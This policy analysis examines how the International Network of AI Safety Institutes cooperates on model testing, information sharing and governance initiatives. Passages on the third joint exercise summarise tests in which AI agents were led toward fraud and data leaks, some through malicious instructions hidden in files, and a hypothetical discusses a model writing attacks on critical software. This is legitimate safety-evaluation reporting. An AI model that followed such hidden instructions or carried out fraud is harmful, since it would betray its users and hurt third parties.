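| 2. Agree guidance | Staff to review drafts; purposes close enough to accept the same text | All ten members |
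| 3. Test a public model together | Testers, translators or analysts; a customer account or a copy of open weights | Three exercises |
| 4. Share confidential results | Permission to share; the means to keep a secret; trust in how the others will use the results | A US–UK agreement; no known exchange across the Network |
| 5. Test an unreleased model together | The developer's consent for each tester; no objection from the host country; specialists available at short notice | UK and US |
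| 6. Act together on a finding | A body at home that can issue warnings or orders; agreement that the danger justifies it | None known |

The first three rungs require no legal authority, and a member with a small staff can contribute to all of them. Sharing confidential results is much harder. An institute that tests a model under an agreement with the developer can share the results only as the agreement allows. The AI Security Institute sees the ability to draw on national security information as an advantage of state evaluators, but a result that includes such information may need an intelligence agency's approval as well as the developer's.

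Only the top rung requires legal authority, and the institute itself does not need to have it. The Korean science minister or the US Commerce Department could act on an institute's finding. Members can also skip rungs. For example, they could jointly warn the public about an open-weight model without having shared anything confidential.

Every participant has to meet the requirements, so the least equipped member limits what all ten can do together. The Network partly avoids this problem by letting members take different roles in a project or not take part.

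### Three joint tests

| Results published | Members | Models | Languages | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from others | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the three tests | Small differences in method changed the scores |
| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Native speakers found errors in automated grading |
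| July 2025 | All except the US | Unnamed open and closed models | 9 | Automated graders could not reliably replace people in judging AI agents |

The American, British and Singaporean testers started with public benchmarks that they knew were probably too easy, because they wanted to study how to test together. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but the Americans measured a score of 96.4% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to the settings for how the software read the model's answers and how long those answers could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

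The teams also deliberately used different prompts in a reading test. The model scored 82.7% for the American team, which had spent extra time improving its prompt, and 73.3% for the British team. Each team reported a margin of error of less than half a point, but this covered only statistical noise, so someone who saw only one result could not have known how much it depended on the prompt.

For the second exercise, members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into ten languages, producing 6,000 new prompts. A language model graded the answers and native speakers checked the grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but that the native speakers found mistakes, especially in Telugu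 and Farsi. The UK institute also ran two sets of cyber tests on Mistral Large, one of which France had written. This time the members agreed on the prompts in advance and used the same software, Inspect, which left them much less work reconciling results afterwards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) cited the exercise in a discussion of how safety training can be less effective in languages other than English. The forum represents developers of frontier models, so its members probably know about the results, but the citation does not show that any of them changed a model in response.

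The third exercise was the largest, and half of it tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others asked for something harmless but involved a file with a hidden malicious instruction. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the better of the two agents passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%.

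These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent also failed a harmless task if it refused or could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in this kind of technical failure. With only 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight points, so small differences between languages mean little.

The automated graders disagreed with people in 23% and 28% of cases on average. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the graders classified the request as harmless. The graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya, which had no dedicated institute when it joined the Network, checked the Kiswahili results and wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

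The other half of the exercise tested hacking skills. The UK institute, the AI Office and Australia ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and Canada, Kenya and Korea helped to analyse the transcripts. Doubling the text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

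None of the exercises set out to judge a particular company's model. In the second, the members warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. In the third, they left out the models' names. This made it easier for a regulator and eight other bodies to publish together, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

### Agreed principles and open questions

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement about evaluations. The AI Security Institute summarises them:

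- set a clear objective before starting
- make methods transparent and results repeatable
- choose settings that suit the purpose of the test
- check the results for faults
- report each evaluation separately
- explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow
- make sure the results are valid, and state their uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these points, but the ones about faults and languages match problems the members had encountered in their own exercises. The members left five questions open: whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would occur, what to prioritize when resources are short, what to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test complete AI systems rather than models.

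The American announcement of this technical list stressed national interests. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, which hosts the US center, wrote that the center took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The British post referred to trust and adoption. The two governments could accept the same eight points for different reasons, which suggests that conflicting purposes do little harm at the lower levels of cooperation.

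### The first guidance and the members' essays

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more practical. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to divide a benchmark into three parts, using a handful of questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Evaluators who adjust the prompts and measure the result on the same questions tend to overestimate the model. The members also recommend checking automated graders against human judgements and comparing scores with the developer's own, since a large gap may mean that the evaluator is running a faulty copy of the model.

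The document draws on several members' work. It builds mainly on a NIST guide and refers readers to Singapore's testing kit and a joint British and American paper on analysing logs. A footnote mentions the validity requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Australia contributed through its new institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

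The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, most questions specific to AI agents, studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a task, or the interpretation of results. These subjects matter most in deciding whether a model is dangerous. The members explain that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and the members plan to focus particularly on agents next. Leaving out interpretation also let them avoid arguing about which score should count as too dangerous, since the AI Office might have to act on the answer but the US center would not.

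Individual members addressed some of the open questions in essays, which give their own answers rather than the Network's. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses the example of a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy. A general test of the underlying model could easily miss this fault, because it depends on the company's documents and filters. Singapore's institute wants testers to reproduce the whole product, including its tools and memory, and to identify failures that are unacceptable however good the average score is.

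INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, the AI Security Institute reports. They can then start with a quick test and go deeper only if they find something. This advice suits small members well, but evaluators with little experience of elicitation may miss a dangerous ability in the quick test and stop too early.

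*What information should AI evaluators share?*, an essay published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), bears most directly on the higher rungs. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. The public might get a general description of a dangerous test, while the developer might need every detail of a weakness to fix it. The Canadian institute suggests that evaluators could securely send results that document jailbreaks to government bodies such as the Network's members. That would take the Network to the fourth rung. But the essay does not explain what an institute should do if the developer objects, or whether the suggestion covers unreleased models.

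### British and American tests of unreleased models

The British and American institutes went further than the Network in its first year. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that by late 2024 their governments had signed a deal to share information and jointly develop evaluations. That year they also tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both governments examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in 2026, although it is unclear how closely they worked together. Their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 seems to belong on the third rung, because they used a version its developer was already hosting.

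The two institutes had similar voluntary agreements with the same companies. Each could get a model from the developer and compare results with the other, so neither had to pass on a model it had received in confidence. Both also had experienced testers and were interested in cyber and biological risks. An institute without its own access to the model would have needed the developer's permission even to read the detailed results.

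Only two members ran these tests, so the tests do not show that the Network as a whole can do the same. Even those two are not assured of access, as the September 2026 dispute over new American models showed.

### A dangerous finding in an unreleased model

A finding can be hard to share more widely. Suppose the UK institute tests an American model two weeks before its release and finds that, with some safeguards off, the model can write working attacks on software used by power companies and mobile-payment services in many countries. The institute has promised the developer to keep its results confidential.

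*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes two questions for such a decision. The first is whether the information includes a company's secrets, and the second is whether it could help someone cause harm or build more capable AI if it leaked. Under this proposal, an institute should share the information with the whole Network if both answers are no. If either answer is yes, it should hold the information back, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It should decide uncertain cases individually. Thurnherr would withhold the results of pre-release tests until the model is released and then treat them as uncertain. For the British finding, the answer to both questions would be yes.

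The institute could tell the developer everything, including the prompts and the attacks that worked. The developer could then strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or limit it to certain customers. It could also decide the safeguards were good enough and release the model on time, and the institute would have no power to stop it.

The institute could give the US center the details if the developer agreed or their existing arrangements allowed it. If the center already had the model, it could repeat the test within days and alert the agencies that protect American networks. It could not block the release itself, but the Commerce Department might, as it did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026. That order cut off every foreign user, so a British warning could lead to a similar order that ended the institute's own access before it finished testing. This gives British officials a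 reason to speak to the developer before they speak to the US government, even though the US government has the most power to act.

The AI Office could demand changes to the model, but only if the developer offered it in the EU, and perhaps not before release. That would give the developer a reason to refuse permission to share the details. Even if the developer agreed, Article 78 might prevent the office from telling the British what it later learned from the developer's documents.

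Japan and Kenya could learn the details before release only if the developer agreed. But the vulnerable software is also part of the danger, so the British government could tell its maker about the flaws and, once a fix was available, urge all its partners to install it. This warning would not have to name the AI model, and even a government with no AI testers could use it. Japan's institute could pass it on to power companies, and the Kenyan office could contact banks and payment services.

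A general warning would be much less useful if the finding concerned biology, because there would be no fix to install. Governments told that an unnamed model might help someone make a pathogen would be alarmed but would not know what to do. Japan could at least prepare its own tests for the public version, but Kenya would probably have to rely on another member's results.

After the release, all members could test the public product wherever it was on sale and see whether its safeguards held. The UK institute could help by sharing its testing method, which reveals less about the developer than the results do. Thurnherr would be cautious about sharing a detailed method, because it could show criminals how to bring out the same ability.

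The Canadian and Thurnherr approaches differ most on what an institute should tell other members before a model is released. Under Canada's, countries that might face attacks would have more time to prepare. Thurnherr's suits the UK institute better for now, because developers can stop cooperating if they think it has shared too much. She notes that her advice may change if institutes gain the power to compel companies. A British regulator that could demand access to models would worry less about losing a developer's goodwill, but would still have to worry about leaks.

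### Why joint work stops at public models

Any explanation has to account for two facts: the Network has stopped at public models, and two of its members have not.

Differences in capacity do not explain this well. If money and staff set the limit, the best-funded members should have gone furthest. The UK institute fits that pattern, but the US center's budget is only slightly larger than that of the Singaporean institute, which has no public record of testing unreleased models with partners. The American institute had some unusually experienced researchers in 2024, so a budget comparison understates what it could offer. Still, Singapore had enough skill to lead the third exercise's tests on fraud and leaked information and to run them in nine languages. Capacity seems to affect the roles members take more than whether they can work together.

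A mismatch in legal authority should make voluntary institutes reluctant to work with the AI Office and more willing to share results with each other. The first prediction did not hold in July 2025, when the AI Office ran cyber tests with the British and Australian institutes. This is weak evidence, because the office could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models and the tests involved no confidential results. The second prediction is a better test. Britain, Canada and Japan could exchange results without the AI Office, but there is no public record of their doing so for an unreleased model, although they may have done so secretly.

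Access fits the pattern better. If access is the main limit, members should cooperate often on models that need no special permission and rarely on others. The first two exercises used open-weight models, and the third used a mix of open and closed models without reporting any early access. The two members that tested an unreleased model together both had agreements with developers. The use of Llama in the 2024 pilot is weak evidence of what members could have obtained, because they wanted to study methods and a public model is the sensible choice for that. It is better evidence that, two years later, no larger group of members has tested an unreleased model.

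Institutes with different purposes should find it easier to agree on measurements than on what the results mean. The 2026 guidance fits this pattern, although it may simply have started with an easier subject. Different purposes are a less convincing explanation for the gap between the third and fifth rungs. The British and American governments jointly assessed Kimi K3 after the US center was newly instructed to promote American technology, and both tested Fable 5. Conflicting purposes did, however, contribute to the September dispute over access.

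The Network's youth is a simpler explanation, but youth alone is not the obstacle. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together about a year after their governments announced them, though ten governments may well need longer than two governments would to trust each other with secrets. If youth were the main problem, the Network's projects should also become steadily more ambitious. At first they did, and in eight months the joint exercises grew from three members testing school mathematics to nine testing AI agents. Since then the Network has mainly produced documents, and the first guidance took 20 months. The AI Security Institute mentions no further joint test in its account of the July 2026 meeting.

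The other rival explanation is that the members' politics have diverged. That should have produced a break after the US government gave its center a new purpose in June 2025. American staff helped analyse the second exercise in February 2025, and the United States was absent from the third in July. But it still sent a representative to the Vancouver meeting where the members presented the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It also hosted the San Diego meeting that December and supplied much of the basis for the guidance. Politics may have kept the United States out of one exercise and slowed the move to harder projects, but it cannot explain why the Network began with a public model in 2024, when the American government was its main sponsor.

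Lack of access is the best of the six explanations for why the Network stopped where it did. A developer could test this by offering an unreleased model to the British, Canadian and Singaporean institutes at the same time. If they tested it together, lack of access would probably have been the main obstacle. If one of them could not find the specialists, capacity would matter more than the record so far suggests. If the US government objected, politics would also matter more than the record suggests.

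## Cooperation in smaller groups and new forums

An institute that cannot share a finding with all nine of its partners may still be able to share it with one or two. In 2026 several members of the Network signed bilateral agreements, mostly with countries whose intelligence agencies already worked with their own. National leaders also issued declarations on frontier AI, each with a different group of signatories.

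### The partnership between Britain and Canada

On 13 October 2026, a day after announcing that the UK institute was testing the latest models, the British government renewed a 2024 agreement with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work:

- standards: making AI security standards compatible and choosing priorities for international ones
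- information: improving the arrangements for sharing it, and exchanging lessons on how to make society more resilient
- technical cooperation: regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods.

The wording on testing is the most tentative. The two governments will establish the regular exchanges but are only "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities", with no date, model or number of staff specified. Coordinated evaluation could mean less than a joint test, since two institutes can test a model separately and then compare scores. The two countries already planned in 2024 to share expertise to strengthen their testing, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, so the new wording is a small advance after more than two years.

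The Cabinet Office does not explain the caution, but one likely reason is that the Canadian institute has no well-documented access to unreleased models. British testers would need the developer's agreement to bring in Canadian colleagues.

The agreement is firmer about sensitive information, which Britain and Canada plan to share through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The intelligence alliance's channels let each country securely send reports to a partner it already trusts to protect them. These could include intelligence about criminals using an AI model or an assessment that draws on secret sources. The UK institute would still need a developer's permission to share results it has promised to keep confidential.

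Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance, so its channels leave out the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea and Singapore. They also offer little protection against American pressure, such as the White House request of September 2026, because the United States is the alliance's most powerful member.

### Other agreements between pairs of members

Britain made a similar agreement with Australia in May 2026. The two institutes will collaborate on testing and exchange research on threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026) lists staff exchanges as part of the deal rather than a possibility. They will also study how AI can strengthen cyber defences, Public Sector Executive reports. Australia and Canada have a memorandum covering the exchange of evaluations and joint research on reducing risks, according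 to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Each of the three countries therefore has an agreement with the other two.

Security ties, and perhaps a common language, are a better explanation than similar powers or resources for why Britain, Canada and Australia chose one another as partners. Their institutes have the same legal authority, since all three can only ask a developer for a model, but the Japanese and Singaporean institutes are in the same position. Britain also spends many times as much on its institute as Canada or Australia does. The smaller partners probably value the agreements because British testers have skills that their own staff lack.

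Governments have also sought to share information outside the alliance. In June 2026 Canada and France announced an agreement that will make it easier to exchange classified information, including on AI, once it comes into force, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France* (2026). The agreement could give France some of the access to classified information that Australia has through the Five Eyes. But a developer's test results are not necessarily classified, and a developer might still object to sending them to a country where the AI Office enforces the law.

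### The UN call and the plan for a monitoring body

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The official list has 22 names, two of them Finnish, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the Network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

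The signatories want companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

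This last proposal is the Finnish and Norwegian plan for an international monitoring body, so the plan and the call are one initiative. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays a Politico report, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He is open to placing it outside the UN if that won over governments that distrust the organisation. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

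The call does not yet create an agency, set thresholds or bind anyone, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. It also provides no money, which matters most to Kenya. The country's president signed a demand for evaluation capacity in every region, but its government had no dedicated institute when it joined the Network.

The text does not mention the Network or any institute. The institutes' clearest invitation came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who encouraged them to work with the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

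An inspection agency would face the same problem as the institutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites under agreements with governments, and the United States, which could admit inspectors to most frontier developers, is hostile to the idea. According to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026), Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without American consent, the new agency could test open-weight models and products on sale, but the Network's members can already do that.

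Another idea is a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, which Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has raised with other leaders. According to Karadeglija, when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation.

### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November, partly by video. The resulting Paris call is the only one of these initiatives that developers signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories published by the Canadian prime minister's office: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments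 did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Canada and France are the only Network members on that list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser, perhaps because its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting. Libnanews (2026) reports that she supported closer exchanges on risk assessment and cited the Japanese institute's expertise, but stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the US treasury secretary also took part, but their countries are not on the list either.

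The call gives the Network a more direct role than the UN text does. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which summarises the French presidency's statement, governments and developers will build on the Network's work to create a common framework for evaluating models. They will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to loss of control over AI systems. They also promise to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository, strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and consider a new mechanism for international cooperation.

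The repository could especially help members with few testers, who could compare results on several models without repeating every test. But it would leave out the dangerous details, such as a working attack on a model's safeguards, that institutes find hardest to obtain from one another. The early warnings could cover some of these cases, depending on who receives them.

The developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. This could widen access, but a developer could keep the promise by inviting private evaluators, as OpenAI did in November, without admitting another government institute. Libnanews notes that the French statement has no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News he agreed with the content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The EU's AI Office can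 already demand information and access from companies that sell their models in the EU. The call would make more difference in countries such as Kenya, where the institute or government office can only ask for information and access.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On 30 November 2026 he set out four principles for it: people must be able to control AI systems, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the technology must benefit the public.

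The UK institute has a larger role here than any institute has in the UN or Paris initiative. 10 Downing Street says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also said he was opening up its "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The offer is not limited to the G20, so the institute could help Kenya or Singapore, but Burnham did not say who would pay for the work or which countries would come first. Helping other governments would also leave British testers less time for the next frontier model.

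Nobody has signed the compact because there is no agreed text. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could be more valuable than the Paris call but harder to reach, since the group works by consensus. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The same report quotes a letter in which the UK institute told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

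The participation of the ten members in these groups and initiatives looks quite different from one column to the next:

| Member | Five Eyes | UN call, at launch | Paris call, initial list | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Signed | Not listed | Member |
| Canada | Yes | Signed | Signed | Member |
| European Union | No | Signed | Not listed | Member |
| France | No | Did not sign | Signed | Member |
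| Japan | No | Did not sign | Took part; not listed | Member |
| Kenya | No | Signed | Not listed | Not a member |
| Korea | No | Did not sign | Not listed | Member |
| Singapore | No | Signed | Not listed | Not a member |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Did not sign | Took part; not listed | President in 2027 |
| United States | Yes | Did not sign | Took part; did not sign | Member |

Only Canada appears in all four columns. Kenya and Singapore signed the UN call but are outside the other three groups. However, a G20 president can invite guests, and Kenya is indirectly represented through the African Union, which is a G20 member. The institutes' mandates explain little of this pattern, and foreign policy probably mattered more. British, Canadian and Singaporean testers all depend on developers' consent, yet their governments made three different choices about the two declarations.

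### Do small groups help the Network or drain it?

The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models together, which the Network as a whole has not done, and supporters of small groups can cite this as evidence. But it is unclear which of the two institutes' similarities helped them succeed. They have similar powers and skills, their governments share intelligence, and both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on safeguards in 2025, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

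The British-Canadian partnership is a better test of whether security ties help institutes cooperate, because the two countries share intelligence but apparently have different access to models. If their institutes jointly test an unreleased model before Canada has an agreement with the model's developer, security ties matter more than the Network's record so far suggests. If they are still only exploring joint testing in a year or two, access is probably the obstacle, even between trusted partners.

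The opposite view is that small groups draw effort away from the wider Network. Canada and Australia have small budgets, and a specialist who works on a bilateral project has less time for Network exercises. Officials who can send a sensitive report to Canberra or Ottawa may also put less effort into preparing a version they could send to Nairobi or Seoul. Over time, the excluded members would have less to contribute, which would give the others less reason to include them.

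There is little evidence for this so far. The Network's last large joint exercise was in July 2025, ten months before Britain and Australia signed their agreement, so the 2026 agreements did not start the slowdown, though they could prolong it. Japan also does not always lose when Britain shares a secret only with Canada. If Britain would otherwise have told nobody, Japan is no worse off, and may even benefit if Canada helps Britain find a solution that the two countries can publish.

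Work by a few members also seems able to reach the rest. Australia and Canada led the Network's work on risks from AI-generated content. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then British technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute's evaluation of Mythos. She spoke of working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but also promised to publish best practice at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Network published its first guidance that month. These examples are good evidence that methods spread, but they give little indication of whether confidential findings do.

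Staff records would help settle whether the small groups draw staff away from joint exercises or help them. Australia and Canada both contributed to the July 2025 exercise. If either contributes much less to the next one while its bilateral work grows, the small groups are probably drawing staff away. If both contribute as much as before and bring methods they developed with Britain, the agreements are helping.

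The most useful evidence about information sharing would be the dates on which each institute received a warning. Suppose the UK institute finds a serious danger and warns Canada on a Monday. If Japan and Kenya receive a usable warning that week, the closer partnership between the UK and Canada has done them little harm. If they hear months later, or from the press, they have reason to complain, particularly if similar warnings used to reach them sooner. Governments may never publish these dates, but the institutes could compare them privately at a Network meeting.

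## Proposals to divide the work

The Network has no formal division of labour. British and American testers have separately assessed some of the same Chinese models, while several other members probably could not run a full frontier evaluation alone. Researchers have proposed better ways to organise the work since before the Network's first meeting. Most plans combine specialisation, tiers and pooling, which solve different problems and carry different risks.

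### Specialization, tiers and pooling

Under specialization, each member takes responsibility for a subject or a kind of test and relies on the others for the rest. For example, Singapore might test how AI agents handle private data, while Britain tests their hacking skills. In a tiered system, members have different rights and duties. Some might vote and read confidential results, while others join only selected projects. Pooling means sharing tools, staff or money, as when one institute publishes its testing software for the others to use.

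The Network could adopt any of these proposals without the others. For example, members could specialize while keeping equal votes, or share software without dividing up the tests. Tiers may offend countries placed near the bottom, and a common fund requires agreement on who pays. Specialization requires the most trust, because a member that stops testing for biological risks must rely entirely on its partners' assessments of them.

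### The main proposals

The most detailed plan came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shortly before the Network's first meeting. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shared, and in return they would help run it and maintain strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose governments had only begun to work on AI safety, would join working groups and see selected material but not vote. Observers, who could include other governments, universities and AI companies, would contribute expertise to particular projects.

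Kenya would probably have started as an associate, because it had not decided on an institute. The tiers would also have let members work with China on some subjects without giving it full access. The Chinese government could have become an associate, or individual Chinese research centres could have joined as observers.

Adan and colleagues added some pooling and specialization. A small secretariat would have permanent British and American representatives and one to three rotating representatives from other core members. A common fund, perhaps with contributions based on national income, could pay for the secretariat and for members that could not afford to take part in a project. Members would join working groups according to their expertise. Adan and colleagues advised against seeking access to unreleased models for the Network as a whole, because the information was too sensitive, the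 members had different regulatory powers and the Network had no way to put pressure on companies.

A month earlier, Araujo and colleagues had outlined a different arrangement. Core members would see most of the information but accept limits on their reach, while outer members would see less but have more freedom in their approach to AI safety. A member that wanted regulatory powers or a broad remit might have preferred an outer tier.

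In 2024, CSIS thought it was too early to assign responsibilities. It recommended that members consider their comparative advantages in expertise, capacity and funding. In the meantime, the American, British and Singaporean institutes could take on more, while members such as Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialized ways. New members might have to show a minimum level of expertise before joining. CSIS also wanted each member's influence to match its contribution, and hoped the United States would earn leadership by committing enough money and time. Britain has since spent far more on its institute than the United States has, so by this standard it has the stronger claim to lead.

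*Safer together*, an article by the non-profit organisation The Future Society, argued that institutes should specialise by subject. Some might concentrate on responding to incidents and others on technical evaluations, which would reduce competition for scarce experts. It also proposed that institutes recognise each other's evaluations, so that a model tested by one would gain credibility with all of them and its developer would avoid repeated testing. But it warned that relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could be very damaging if political changes ended the cooperation.

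The Future Society compared three kinds of secretariat. One that rotated between countries, like the G7 presidency, would share influence but might lose track of long projects. A permanent office in one country would be more stable, though other members might suspect it of bias. One hosted by the UN or the OECD could draw on its host's legitimacy and funding system, but the host's procedures might slow the response to new risks.

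The Centre for Future Generations compared the institutes' funding and roles and concluded that the EU should divide its own work. The AI Office would focus on enforcing the law, and a new institution would assess risks, perhaps as part of a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva.

Later proposals have been more specific about subjects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that one institute could work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, while another measured how much models help people with biology. Thurnherr would have the British and American institutes share evaluation software by default, because sharing it carries little risk and lets other institutes contribute sooner. In November 2026, after the UK institute lost access for 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that it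 become a research hub for subjects such as verifying and tracing what AI agents do. They argue that it could be an honest broker because Britain is not an AI superpower. Much of this research would also depend less on early access to models than the institute's current testing does.

Smaller states have considered pooling tools, staff and money among themselves. Participants at a 2026 meeting in New Delhi cited a Southeast Asian AI safety network as an example, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some participants at a discussion in Ottawa that June suggested middle powers could create a new authority over AI companies. This would combine their bargaining power as well.

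### What the members have adopted

| Proposal | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of membership | Adan and colleagues; Araujo and colleagues | No sign of formal tiers |
| Influence in proportion to contribution | CSIS | No published rule |
| Secretariat | Adan and colleagues; *Safer together* | Britain has been Network Coordinator since December 2025 |
| Common fund | Adan and colleagues | None known; members and others made separate research pledges in 2024 |
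| Specialization by subject | CSIS; *Safer together* | Informal, project by project |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | *Safer together* | None known |
| Shared software | Thurnherr | Inspect, from Britain, and Moonshot, from Singapore |

The coordinator's role most resembles a permanent secretariat in one country, but the members have published no rules giving Britain a secretariat's powers or budget.

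Some specialization has developed without a plan. In the third joint exercise, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Deval Pandya, an adviser to the Canadian institute, said that the institute was focusing on synthetic content because the topic had not received enough attention, according to Communications of the ACM. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote an essay on a different open question about evaluation, and ISED lists the AI Office's safety unit as a fourth contributor to the series. These are weak commitments, because an institute that writes about a subject has not promised to cover it for the other members, and they have not promised to avoid it.

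### An example of comparative advantage

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why two countries can gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. The same reasoning applies to AI safety institutes.

A large institute has 120 team-weeks a year (three teams working 40 weeks each), and a small one has 40. The large institute needs three team-weeks for a cyber test and three for a language test, which checks a model's safeguards in a language other than English. The small institute needs ten for a cyber test and five for a language test.

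| | Large institute | Small institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each divides its time equally | 20 cyber, 20 language | 2 cyber, 4 language | 22 cyber, 24 language |
| The small institute specializes | 24 cyber, 16 language | 0 cyber, 8 language | 24 cyber, 24 language |

The large institute is faster at both kinds of test. But in the time the small institute takes to run one cyber test, it could run two language tests, while the large one could run only one. If the small institute does only language tests, the large one can move 12 team-weeks from language to cyber. Together they then complete two more cyber tests and the same number of language tests as before, with no extra staff.

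The gain is about 9% more cyber tests, and it depends on the institutes having different relative strengths. If the small institute needed ten weeks for either kind of test, it would be slower than the large one by the same factor at both, and specialization would gain nothing. The gain is also easy to lose, because the large institute could run two more cyber tests itself with six extra team-weeks. If meetings, translation and secure communications took more time than that, the institutes would do better to work separately.

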